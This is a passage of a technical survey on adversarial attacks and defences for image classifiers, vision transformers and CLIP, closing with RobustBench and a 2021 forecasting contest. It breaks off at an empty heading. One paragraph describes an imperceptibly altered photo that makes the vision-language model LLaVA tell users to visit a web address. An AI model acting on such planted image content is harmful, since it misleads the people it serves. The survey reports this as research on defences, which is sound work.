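The pixel attack worked best on ResNets, and the phase attack worked best on the plain ViTs and the Swin transformer. When the attacks were strong enough to succeed on most pictures, transformers were at least as robust as ResNets to the pixel attack but more vulnerable to the phase and magnitude attacks. When the changes were roughly one brightness step or less (above 45 to 50 decibels), the ViTs were about as robust as ResNets to phase and magnitude attacks and more robust to pixel attacks. The transformers' lead in the 2021 studies thus came from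 testing tiny changes made directly to the pixels, the only combination that favours them.

Kim and colleagues also combined the Fourier magnitudes of one picture with the phases of another. ViT-B/16 gave the mixture the label of the picture that supplied the phases in 33.9% of cases, and ResNet-50 did so in 2.0%. People can usually recognise the picture that supplied the phases, so the transformer may be closer to human vision in this respect, but its greater reliance on phase also gives an attacker a different feature to perturb.

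The exact rankings warrant caution because part of any measured difference may come from how well the attack worked, as with the attacks on capsule networks. On ResNet-50, a phase attack restricted to the highest frequencies worked better than an unrestricted one. The unrestricted attack could have made the same changes, so its optimiser must have missed them.

### Attacks on single patches

An attacker can also change one small area of an image by any amount. The change is visible, but a person can still recognise the rest of the picture. In *Patch-Fool*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) designed such an attack for transformers. The attack adds up the attention that each patch receives in the fifth layer, picks the patch with the highest total, and changes it to raise both the classification loss and the attention the patch receives. For ResNets, it picks the patch to which the loss is most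 sensitive.

Fu and colleagues changed one patch, about half a percent of the picture, and reduced the accuracy of DeiT-S, a transformer, to 6.25% and that of ResNet-50 to 24.00%. When they limited the change within the patch to 8/255, the transformer did better, with 66.83% against 51.16%. With a limit of 128/255 it did worse again, with 14.50% against 24.64%. They concluded that transformers are worse at resisting dense, strong changes in one place but better at resisting weak or scattered ones.

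A better attack removed most of this contrast. In *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, Croce and Hein (2022) tried every position on the transformer's patch grid and positions where the altered square overlaps four patches, then spent most of the computation on the most promising fifth of these positions. Accuracy fell to 0% for DeiT-S and 1.2% for ResNet-50. It was 4.1% for XCiT-S, a transformer that includes some convolution. Croce and Hein used a different sample of test pictures, but that is unlikely to explain ResNet-50's drop from 24% to 1.2%.

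Training also affects robustness to patch attacks. Bai and colleagues used an attack that pastes four textured patches over up to a tenth of the picture. Under this attack, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 19.7%. The transformer's training recipe included CutMix, which pastes pieces into training images and so gives the network practice with covered areas. ResNet-50 reached 49.1% when trained with CutMix alone and 52.4% with CutMix and a second image alteration.

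### Transformers trained against attacks

At the standard perturbation budget, only adversarial training made convolutional networks or transformers substantially robust, and it was hard to get working on transformers. Bai and colleagues first trained DeiT-S against one-step attacks at 4/255 with its usual data augmentation, but it reached only about 4% accuracy under five-step PGD because the augmentation and attacks together made the images too hard to learn from. Introducing the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs raised accuracy to about 44%.

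The resulting DeiT-S had 35.50% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 26.41% for ResNet-50. Bai and colleagues then tried training the ResNet with the transformer's methods, but the AdamW optimiser made training collapse and the strong image alterations made it unstable. ResNets normally use ReLU, an activation function with a sharp corner at zero, while transformers use a smooth one called GELU. With GELU, ResNet-50 reached 35.51%, which eliminated the transformer's advantage, although the two training recipes were never identical.

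Tang and colleagues found a different benefit of transformers, which lost less clean accuracy under adversarial training. ResNet-50's clean accuracy fell from 76.3% to 57.8%, while ViT-B/16's fell from 66.6% to 60.1%. When they attacked only some of the training images, ViT-B/16's clean accuracy rose instead, to 70.0%, and its worst-case score at the middle attack budgets rose from 0.06% to 22.3%.

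Croce and Hein looked for the parts of newer architectures that make adversarial training work better. They used ConvNeXt, a 2022 convolutional network whose designers had changed a ResNet step by step to resemble a Swin transformer, without adding attention. The table shows networks of similar size, all trained against ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255. The last column gives results for a kind of attack not used in training, with a Euclidean (ℓ2) budget of 2.

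| Network | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ attack, 4/255 | ℓ2 attack, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with GELU | 68.9% | 36.7% | 19.2% |
| DeiT-S | 66.4% | 35.6% | 40.1% |
| XCiT-S | 72.8% | 41.7% | 45.3% |
| Modified ResNet-50 | 69.9% | 44.0% | 34.3% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 70.7% | 46.2% | 30.6% |

ConvNeXt-T beat the ResNet by 9.5 points on the attack used in training. The modified ResNet-50, with only two further changes, achieved most of that gain. Its first layer cuts the image into separate patches, as a transformer does, and its later filters each work on a single channel. Croce and Hein took the two transformers from other researchers, who had trained them differently, so the table doesn't prove that ConvNeXt is the better architecture.

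To separate the effects, Croce and Hein trained each intermediate design for only 16 passes. The plain ResNet-50 started at 28.1% robust accuracy. Replacing ReLU with GELU raised this to 29.6%, while the patch-cutting first layer alone lowered it to 27.4%. Together, the two changes gave 33.4%. Adding the single-channel filters raised it to 35.0%. Some of the remaining steps lowered accuracy, but the complete ConvNeXt-T reached 37.9%. Against the ℓ2 attack, the patch-cutting layer made the largest difference, alone raising accuracy from 16.7% to 35.4%.

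Without adversarial training, ConvNeXt-S was about as vulnerable as the older VGG16 in Shao and colleagues' tests, keeping 15.9% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.001 and none at 0.003. The newer design makes adversarial training more effective but does not replace it. Even with adversarial training, ConvNeXt-T loses about a third of its correct answers under attack.

Later results have not clearly favoured either transformers or convolutional networks. *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2023) found that the robustness of adversarially trained transformers generalises better, and very large transformers have set records since 2024. On natural distribution shift, Bai and colleagues had still credited attention with an advantage, because DeiT-S scored 9.0 points higher than ResNet-50 on a set of unusually difficult photographs.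 Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, then matched transformers on such tests with purely convolutional networks that cut the input into patches, use larger filters and have fewer activation and normalisation layers. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, compared ConvNeXt with leading transformers and found no clear winner on these shifts either. Both families relied too much on textures and backgrounds.

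## CLIP and contrastive image-text pretraining

Vision transformers were a new architecture but were still mostly trained to predict labels. OpenAI's CLIP was instead trained on 400 million images from the web and the text that came with them. A caption usually carries more information about an image than a label does, so CLIP is a test of whether adversarial vulnerability comes from training on bare labels.

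### How CLIP learns and classifies

CLIP consists of two networks. An image encoder φ, which can be a ResNet or a vision transformer, turns a picture x into a vector. A text encoder ψ turns a piece of text t into a vector of the same length. CLIP compares the two by their cosine similarity,

cos(φ(x), ψ(t)) = φ(x)·ψ(t) / (‖φ(x)‖ ‖ψ(t)‖),

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

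Each step of contrastive training takes a batch of pictures with their captions and computes the similarity of every picture to every caption. The loss is low when each picture is more similar to its own caption than to the other captions, and each caption is more similar to its own picture than to the other pictures. Nobody has to label the pictures, because they are already paired with captions on the web.

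To classify a picture, the user writes a sentence tₖ for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP chooses the class

arg max over k of cos(φ(x), ψ(tₖ)).

This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no labelled examples of the classes. A new list of classes only requires new sentences. In practice, OpenAI combined 80 differently worded sentences for each class.

### Robustness to natural distribution shift

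CLIP's reputation for robustness comes from the paper that introduced it, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. In it, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) reported that zero-shot CLIP models shrink the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under distribution shift "by up to 75%". At that rate, CLIP would lose 10 points where an ordinary classifier lost 40. The claim appears in a section on natural distribution shift and does not cover adversarial attacks.

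Radford and colleagues used a measure called effective robustness. Among ordinary ImageNet classifiers, accuracy on a shifted test set rises predictably with accuracy on ImageNet. If β(a) is the shifted accuracy one would expect from a classifier with ImageNet accuracy a, a network's effective robustness is

(its shifted accuracy) − β(its ImageNet accuracy).

All the zero-shot CLIP models scored much better than expected. Radford and colleagues reasoned that a zero-shot model should not be able to exploit patterns that hold only in ImageNet, since it never trained on ImageNet. This argument does not apply to an attacker, who can search for whatever patterns the model does use.

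*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with several image encoders. The table gives the accuracies it reports for two of them. "Standard" means a network of the same design trained to classify ImageNet.

| Test set | Standard ResNet-101 | CLIP ResNet-101 | Standard ViT-B/16 | CLIP ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
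| ImageNet | 76.2% | 62.3% | 84.2% | 66.9% |
| ImageNetV2 (new photographs, same method) | 64.3% | 56.1% | 74.1% | 62.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 41.1% | 38.1% | 48.5% |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons, toys) | 37.7% | 68.0% | 50.9% | 77.8% |
| ObjectNet (odd viewpoints and settings) | 32.6% | 44.2% | 51.1% | 53.5% |
| ImageNet-A (unusually hard photographs) | 2.7% | 29.4% | 50.6% | 49.4% |

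CLIP's advantage is largest on sketches and artistic renditions. On hard photographs, the CLIP transformer only matches the standard one, but its ImageNet accuracy is much lower, so its effective robustness is still high. Wang and colleagues also found signs that some of CLIP's training images overlap with the test sets, which could explain part of the gain.

CLIP differed from ordinary classifiers in both its training pictures and its use of language. Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, separated the effects of these differences using ImageNet-Captions, a set of ImageNet pictures with accompanying text. They trained CLIP-style models on the pictures and text, and ordinary classifiers on the same pictures without the text. Both kinds followed roughly the same trend on most natural distribution shifts,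 so language supervision gave no extra robustness when the pictures stayed the same. Neither kind came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP models.

*Interpreting CLIP* (2023) supports this. For each architecture it covers, CLIP models pretrained on large web collections were the most robust to these shifts, while those pretrained on ImageNet-Captions were not robust. Captions may still have helped indirectly, since they let OpenAI use 400 million images without paying anyone to label them.

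### Gradient attacks

Existing attacks work on CLIP with almost no change, because once the user has chosen the class sentences, their vectors are fixed. The similarities between those vectors and the image's vector then serve as class scores, as in an ordinary classifier.

Stanislav Fort used gradients to attack zero-shot CLIP in 2021. In *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022) studied such attacks on ImageNet and 15 other datasets, with a perturbation budget of 1/255, a quarter of the usual ImageNet budget. Plain CLIP averaged 64.56% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 6.57% under attack.

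Later measurements of CLIP's accuracy under attack were even lower. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, ran ten steps of PGD against CLIP with a ViT-B/32 encoder. Its average accuracy over 16 datasets fell from 61.51% to 2.70% at a perturbation size of 1/255 and to 0.09% at 4/255. On ImageNet, its accuracy fell from 59.69% to 1.15% at 1/255 and to zero at 4/255.

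These results show that CLIP is vulnerable but don't compare it with a standard network of the same design. Wang and colleagues made that comparison with ten attack methods on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The table gives some of their results at 8/255.

| Attack | Standard ResNet-50 | CLIP ResNet-50 | Standard ViT-B/16 | CLIP ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full test set) | 76.1% | 59.9% | 84.2% | 66.9% |
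| FGSM, white-box | 8.3% | 5.9% | 16.1% | 6.7% |
| Basic Iterative Method, white-box | 0.1% | 0% | 0.7% | 0% |
| FGSM, computed on another network | 54.4% | 53.2% | 78.9% | 62.7% |
| NES, which only queries the network | 57.9% | 30.5% | 75.5% | 42.8% |

Wang and colleagues concluded that CLIP is less robust than standard models under attack. The iterative white-box attack defeats all the networks at this budget, so the size of the change needed is a more informative comparison. For half the pictures, the Basic Iterative Method could fool the standard ViT-B/16 with a change of at most 0.004, about one brightness step, and the CLIP version with at most 0.001.

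CLIP's lower clean accuracy accounts for some of the other differences. When FGSM perturbations were computed on another network, both transformers kept about 94% of their clean accuracy, while CLIP's ResNet-50 kept 89% and the standard ResNet-50 kept 71%. The NES attack instead estimates the gradient by querying the target network on slightly different versions of the image. Under NES, the CLIP transformer kept 64% of its clean accuracy and the standard one kept 90%. CLIP therefore seems easier to fool when the attacker works on CLIP itself, but not when the perturbations come from another model.

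Wang and colleagues also replaced the handwritten class sentences with wording chosen automatically to reduce the classification loss, but this made little difference to robustness. They attributed CLIP's performance mainly to how its image encoder represents pictures, which better wording doesn't change.

The same pretrained model can thus do well on natural distribution shifts and badly under adversarial attack. Its web training data contains many sketches, paintings and oddly framed photographs like those in the shifted test sets, but hardly any pictures altered to raise the model's own loss.

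### Words written on the picture

CLIP can also misclassify an object because of a handwritten label on it, a weakness that ordinary classifiers largely lack. In 2021, Goh and colleagues at OpenAI stuck a piece of paper with the word "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. This typographic attack needs no gradients, and the attacker only has to know a class name. The label exceeds the usual limits on pixel changes, but a person still sees an apple.

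The weakness probably follows from the training task. Pictures on the web often contain words that also appear in their captions, such as shop signs, book titles and brand names, so reading those words helps CLIP match pictures with captions. Wang and colleagues point to units inside CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. At test time, each class is represented by a sentence containing its name, so writing "iPod" on a picture can move the picture's vector towards the vector for "a photo of an iPod". Learning to read helps a classifier much less when it is trained only on ImageNet labels.

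To measure the effect, Wang and colleagues printed the name of a random wrong class at eight random places on each picture in the ImageNet validation set, and at four on each CIFAR-10 picture. Standard models served as a control, because the printed words cover parts of the picture for them too. CLIP models were much more vulnerable, with an average performance drop of 34.7%.

This makes it less clear that richer training signals would bring models closer to what people mean. CLIP learned that the words in a picture often name what it shows, which is true of images on the web. But someone who asks which object is in a photograph usually wants the name of the object itself, here the apple, rather than a word written in the picture.

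### Adversarial fine-tuning

CLIP is expensive to train, so most researchers tried to repair the finished model. Mao and colleagues described a dilemma: without adversarial training CLIP is vulnerable, but ordinary adversarial training destroys its ability to classify things it wasn't trained on. Their solution, TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), keeps the written class names in the loss. It attacks each training picture and then adjusts the image encoder so that the attacked picture z moves closer to the sentence for its true class y and away from the other classes:

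min over φ of Σ max over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of −log( exp cos(φ(z), ψ(t_y)) / Σₖ exp cos(φ(z), ψ(tₖ)) ).

This is Mądry and colleagues' nested problem with similarities replacing ordinary scores. A public defence challenge accompanying the paper *Understanding and Benchmarking Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Foundation Models* (2023) lists these starting results.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
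|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 64.56% | 6.57% |
| Standard adversarial training | 18.49% | 10.62% |
| TeCoA, training only a visual prompt | 53.00% | 32.00% |
| TeCoA, fine-tuning the encoder | 55.97% | 38.18% |

A visual prompt is a learned addition to the input that does not change the encoder's weights. Fine-tuning the encoder raised robust accuracy by almost 32 points and lowered clean accuracy by 8.6 points.

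The average includes large losses on some kinds of pictures. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with TeCoA on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of 100,000 small pictures in 200 classes. Clean accuracy rose from 57.64% to 70.86% on Tiny ImageNet but fell from 83.88% to 29.98% on Food101, which contains photographs of dishes. Robust accuracy at 1/255 was 48.64% on Tiny ImageNet and 13.90% on Food101. Fine-tuning on a larger and more varied collection would probably cause smaller losses.

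Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, traced such losses to two features of TeCoA. First, TeCoA adjusts the encoder using only the sentences for the classes in the fine-tuning set, which can badly distort how pictures relate to other text. Second, it uses cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the picture's vector, so fine-tuning can change that length arbitrarily. This matters because many vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, use CLIP's image encoder and depend on the vector's length as well as its direction.

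Their alternative, FARE, uses neither labels nor text. It keeps a copy of the original encoder, φ₀, and trains the new one to give every attacked picture the vector that φ₀ gave the unaltered picture. The loss for a picture x is

max over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖².

If this loss is small, the new encoder is stable and also agrees with the old one on unaltered pictures. Schlarmann and colleagues proved that any change in a picture's similarity to any text t is then small too:

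|cos(φ(x), ψ(t)) − cos(φ₀(x), ψ(t))| ≤ min( 2/‖φ₀(x)‖, 2/‖φ(x)‖ ) · ‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖.

The bound covers class names that did not appear in fine-tuning. The fine-tuning took two passes through ImageNet with ten-step PGD and used about 0.2% of the computation needed to train CLIP originally.

They then put the new encoders into LLaVA, a vision-language model, without retraining the rest of it. On a set of questions about pictures, LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder scored 74.5%, and 0% under an attack at 4/255. With FARE trained at 4/255, it scored 68.3% on clean images and 30.5% under attack. With TeCoA, it scored 63.2% and 31.7%, so FARE's advantage over TeCoA on this test was in clean accuracy. Across four captioning and question-answering tests, which are scored on different scales, LLaVA's average under attack was 26.3 with FARE, 24.0 with TeCoA and 1.0 with the original encoder.

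Schlarmann and colleagues also tried attacks that force a particular output. An imperceptibly altered photograph of a busy street made ordinary LLaVA tell the user to visit a web address, while LLaVA with the FARE encoder described the street. They computed attacks directly against the models that used the fine-tuned encoders, so these results don't depend on hiding a defence from the attacker.

Fine-tuning at 4/255 lowers CLIP's clean accuracy on ImageNet-A by about 50 points with TeCoA and about 45 even with FARE, according to *Double Visual Defense* (2025), which instead trains CLIP against attacks from the start on web-scale data. CLIP had beaten older ResNets by a wide margin on ImageNet-A's unusually hard photographs, so fine-tuning for adversarial robustness removes much of its natural robustness.

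Other researchers tried to reduce the loss of clean accuracy with better text. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) fine-tunes with full captions instead of class names. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares eight methods after fine-tuning on the same set of captioned images. TeCoA had the lowest clean accuracy on nearly every test, and the paper's new method had the highest on most.

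### Defences that act at test time

A defence that leaves CLIP's weights alone could avoid most of this cost. Xing and colleagues noticed that attacked pictures are oddly stable. When they added a little random noise n to a picture and measured how far its vector moved,

τ = ‖φ(x + n) − φ(x)‖ / ‖φ(x)‖,

attacked pictures moved less than unaltered ones. Their defence, test-time counterattacks, treats a small τ as a warning. If τ is below 0.2, the user runs PGD on the incoming picture to push its vector as far as possible from where it started, which often moves it out of the region where the attacker had put it. If τ is larger, the user adds only the random noise.

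The table gives average accuracies from their tests on 16 datasets. They fine-tuned the TeCoA and FARE models on Tiny ImageNet at the same budget as the attack.

| Model | Clean, 1/255 setting | Robust, 1/255 | Clean, 4/255 setting | Robust, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 61.51% | 2.70% | 61.51% | 0.09% |
| TeCoA | 40.25% | 26.54% | 35.57% | 10.03% |
| FARE | 51.02% | 20.00% | 46.17% | 3.67% |
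| Test-time counterattacks | 59.75% | 39.17% | 55.99% | 20.63% |

Counterattacks seem to give the most robustness with the smallest average loss of clean accuracy. The loss is uneven, though, and in the 4/255 setting clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 59.69% to 34.00%. More importantly, the attacker in these tests knew CLIP's weights but not that the user would counterattack. Xing and colleagues acknowledged that an adaptive attack might break the defence and sketched one in which the attacker maximises a loss that includes an approximate counterattack.

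*ATAC* (2025) reported the missing test and introduced another defence. ATAC flips and rotates each picture in five ways and records the direction in which each change moves the picture's vector. If the directions agree closely, it treats the picture as attacked and shifts the vector to undo the damage. Under ordinary PGD at 4/255, ATAC's average robust accuracy over 13 datasets was 80.94%, higher than its clean accuracy of 60.20%. On Country211, where the task is to guess the country where a photograph was taken, ATAC was right on 16.45% of unaltered pictures and 65.55% of attacked ones.

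Attacking a photograph shouldn't make a defence better at recognising the country it shows, and ATAC's developers suspected that the attack was revealing the correct answer. PGD uses the true label to push a picture away from its class, so the direction of the push reveals that class and ATAC can reverse it. They confirmed this on six datasets. Raising the attack budget to half the full brightness range increased ATAC's average accuracy to 88.74%. Athalye and colleagues list a larger budget that doesn't help the attacker as a symptom of a faulty evaluation. When the attacker instead aimed for a chosen wrong class, with a budget of 4/255, accuracy fell to 35.44%.

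The developers then designed attacks against each defence. The stronger attack on ATAC maximises the loss over the entire procedure, including the flips and rotations, while ensuring that it triggers the correction. On six datasets at 4/255, it reduced ATAC's average accuracy from 76.67% to 7.21%. The corresponding attack on test-time counterattacks reduced their accuracy from 16.46% to 1.28%.

When the attacker knows about ATAC, its robust accuracy is 7.21%, barely above the 6.8% that TeCoA averaged under ordinary PGD on the same six datasets. The 7.21% is also only an upper bound, since it comes from the developers' own attack and a stronger one could lower it. ATAC does preserve more clean accuracy, 57% against 33% for TeCoA. Researchers still propose methods of this type, as in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026), which builds on the counterattack idea, and *Backdoor as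 Probe* (2026).

### Robust text encoders

These repairs protect the image encoder, but an attacker may also be able to change the text, for instance when CLIP sorts news articles by topic or guides an image generator. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) adapted FARE to this problem in *Robustness in Both Domains*. Their method, LEAF, trains the text encoder to give a sentence with one altered character nearly the same vector as the original.

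Characters can't change by small amounts, so PGD doesn't apply. LEAF's training attack tries a space at each of 50 random positions, keeps the most harmful position, and then tries 50 random characters there. LEAF training raised accuracy on AG-News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, from 44.5% to 63.3% under the worst one-character change that a separate, slower attack could find. Training on purely random changes gave about half of this gain.

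How much the training lowers image classification accuracy depends on which character changes it allows. When it allowed changes that turn one English word into another, the text encoder learned to ignore real differences in meaning, and clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 74.7% to 65.5%. The loss was small when Abad Rocamora and colleagues ruled out these changes. A robust text encoder doesn't help against words written on a picture, because those reach CLIP through the image encoder.

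### Scale and attacks without gradients

CLIP is one of many large pretrained models, and Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, asked whether scale makes such models more robust in general. They compared 36 published models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion pictures. Their measure, the attack success rate, is the share of correctly classified pictures that a model gets wrong after the attack. Averaged over six categories of attack, it followed

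success rate = 55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀(number of training pictures)

and, in a separate fit,

success rate = 141.18 − 13.39 · log₁₀(number of weights).

The success rate was thus about 3 points lower for models trained on ten times as many pictures, and about 13 points lower for models with ten times as many weights. Larger models also tend to have more training data (the correlation was 0.59), so Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together. The effect of tenfold data then shrank to 0.46 points, while the effect of tenfold weights was still 12.53. By the combined formula, going from ImageNet's 1.2 million pictures to 22 billion lowers the success rate by only 2 points for a model of the same size.

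This is compatible with the evidence that larger ordinarily trained networks remain defenceless, because none of the six categories used gradients. The categories were random changes to colour and brightness, two kinds of geometric pattern laid over the picture, manipulations involving added objects, common corruptions such as blur, and artistic renditions. Zimmerli and colleagues set no limit on the size of the change, and the attacker knew nothing about the model. Most of these tests are closer to natural distribution shift than to PGD, because nobody searches for the change that does the most harm to a particular network. Zimmerli and colleagues name gradient-based attacks as the next thing to test.

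Even on these tests, most CLIP models did worse than the amount of their training data would predict. Zimmerli and colleagues suspected that the poor quality of picture-caption pairs from the web was to blame. Model size may explain part of the shortfall. For a small CLIP model with 151 million weights and 2 billion training pictures, the formula based on data alone predicts that 26% of attacks succeed, and the combined formula predicts 31%. Still, attacks succeeded only 10.3% of the time against the most robust model, DINOv2-G, which learned without captions or labels from 142 million carefully selected pictures. Two models nearly matched it, but they were trained on about 155 times as many picture-text pairs as DINOv2-G had pictures.

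Six volunteers did better than any of the models at sorting pictures overlaid with a coloured geometric pattern into ten classes. The volunteers were still more than 93% accurate when the pattern was about half opaque, while the best models were about 87% accurate. One of those models was a ResNet-50 trained on pictures with such patterns. This training also helped with patterns that had new shapes and angles, but not with patterns in new colours.

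## The robustness leaderboard and the 2021 forecasting contest

By 2020 there were more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, and their reported robust accuracies came from attacks of very different strength. Croce and colleagues launched RobustBench that year to test published defences in one standard way. Its main ranking is for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, and it shows the best robust accuracy reached by a given date. In 2021, entrants in a forecasting contest predicted how that figure would change.

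### Which defences RobustBench accepts

RobustBench assumes a white-box attacker. The organisers ask for a public paper and the trained weights, and run AutoAttack on each submitted network themselves. If the developers withhold the weights, their entry appears as unverified, and the organisers may remove it. A separate column gives the lowest accuracy any attack has achieved against each network, so outsiders can correct a score downwards.

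RobustBench excludes three kinds of defence:

- Networks whose gradients are zero, for instance because they round the pixel values first. An attacker then needs either a method without gradients, which is usually weaker, or a substitute gradient designed for that network.
- Networks with a random component. Their answer to the same picture can change from one run to the next, so even the definition of robust accuracy is different, and the randomness makes standard attacks much less effective.
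- Networks that run an optimisation loop every time they classify a picture. Computing gradients back through the loop is very difficult or extremely expensive.

These are largely the same tricks that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found behind broken defences in 2018. Croce and Hein illustrate the trouble with randomness using a randomised CIFAR-10 defence by Grathwohl and colleagues. Square Attack left it with 79.32% accuracy and FAB left it with 63.07%, while the first version of PGD left 11.69%. All four attacks together left 9.92%.

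Croce and colleagues grant that randomness can improve robustness and that their rules may bias the ranking, and they promise to relax the rules if someone finds a reliable standard test. For now, the rules exclude many defences that act at test time, including the counterattacks proposed for CLIP, which run PGD on the incoming picture. The rules also affect purification, in which a generative model cleans each picture before the classifier sees it, usually by adding random noise and then removing it. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) reports state-of-the-art results for such a method compared with networks listed on RobustBench. A good AutoAttack score for a randomised purifier is weaker evidence of robustness than the same score for an ordinary network.

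A defence can also satisfy all three rules and still get too high a score. AutoAttack had left Xiao and colleagues' network with 18.50% accuracy, but when Croce and colleagues restarted Square Attack from 30 random points instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.40%. They then added an automatic warning that flags possible gradient masking whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. At the time, Xiao and colleagues' network was the only entry that set it off.

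### What a score at 8/255 can show

For conventional adversarially trained networks, the scores seem to be close to the truth. The two best attacks on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network give scores only 0.03 points apart. This may make the scores look slightly more reliable than they are, since researchers have tried so many attacks on that network that some may be tuned to it. But adding the MultiTargeted attack to AutoAttack also barely changed the scores of the leading entries, lowering the top entry of March 2021 from 66.58% to 66.56% and the one before it from 65.88% to 65.87%. People have kept looking for better attacks, and *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) tested attack combinations assembled by a program on the top 15 defences in this ranking.

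Networks that ranked higher for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures also tended to have higher robust accuracy when Croce and colleagues attacked them on other collections of small pictures with the same classes. But robust accuracy is an average over all ten classes. It varied greatly between them, and many networks were especially bad at deer.

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, argued that the budget of 8/255 is unrealistically large because a simple program can detect changes of that size. Their detector splits a picture into waves, as in the Fourier attacks on vision transformers, and passes the strength of each wave to a random forest classifier trained on examples of the attack. AutoAttack fooled their undefended CIFAR-10 network on every picture, but the detector detected all of the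 attacked pictures. It missed 53% of those made by DeepFool and 43% of those made by the Carlini-Wagner attack, which both look for the smallest change that fools the network.

They also argued that results on CIFAR-10 don't carry over to larger images. The detector missed 11% of AutoAttack's changes on ImageNet images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, but only 4.3% at 64 by 64 pixels.

I expect these detection rates to fall against an attacker who tries to avoid the detector. None of the attacks tested did, and detectors of this kind have a poor record against those that do, as with the capsule networks that reconstructed their input. The objection is still fair for practical security, where an attacker has no reason to make the largest change allowed if a smaller one would work. It has less bearing on whether classifiers are still vulnerable, because a network that fails at 8/255 fails whether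 or not a detector flags the image. Croce and colleagues themselves call robustness to such small changes necessary but not sufficient, and warn that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in use.

### The record from 2017 to 2022

The table shows the main steps in the CIFAR-10 record under AutoAttack at 8/255 and the best 2020 and 2021 results for networks trained without extra photographs.

| Date | Entry | Network | Outside photographs | Robust accuracy |
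|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | wide ResNet | no | 44% |
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | yes | 59.53% |
| October 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | no | 57.20% |
| October 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | yes | 65.88% |
| March 2021 | Rebuffi and colleagues | WideResNet-106-16 | no, but generated pictures | 64.64% |
| March 2021 | Rebuffi and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | yes | 66.58% |
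| October 2021 | Gowal and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | no, but generated pictures | 66.10% |

The score of 66.58% set in March 2021 was still the highest at the end of 2022, so the record rose by 0.70 points between October 2020 and June 2022, equal to 70 of the 10,000 test images.

Research on robustness had not stopped. Over almost the same period, generated images brought networks trained without outside photographs almost level with the record, but the top score doesn't reflect this progress.

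The flat stretch is also weak evidence about the effect of scale. The record networks of October 2020 and March 2021 had the same architecture and both used extra photographs, so the 0.70-point gain between them came mostly from changes in training. Even in the earlier jump to 65.88%, the larger network accounted for only about half the gain. Every entry in the table, whatever its size, was trained against attacks.

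### The contest

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, described the contest in *Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting* (2021), a post on his blog, Bounded Regret. His research group had commissioned six questions for professional forecasters. Two were geopolitical, and each of the other four was about the best published result on a benchmark as of 30 June in each year from 2022 to 2025.

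The contest ran on Hypermind, a forecasting platform, from August to the end of September 2021. Forecasters gave a probability distribution for each answer, and Hypermind paid them according to how much probability they put near the result. Each question had a prize pool of $5,000, and forecasts for later years paid more. About 60 to 70 people took part, so the average prize per person for one benchmark in one year was only about $20.

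The table gives the combined forecasts for June 2022 and the results.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | competition mathematics problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | recognising what happens in a video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 under attack | robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% |

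Robustness was the only benchmark on which the forecasters overestimated progress. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because it suggested that machine learning systems' capabilities were improving quickly while their safety properties were improving slowly.

The forecast of 70.4% was reasonable given past progress. The record had risen from 44% in 2017 by a little over five points a year on average. At that pace it would have gained another four or five points by the following June, and the forecasters expected just under four. But in June the record was still 66.6%, the score that Rebuffi and colleagues had published five months before the contest opened.

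### How much the miss tells us

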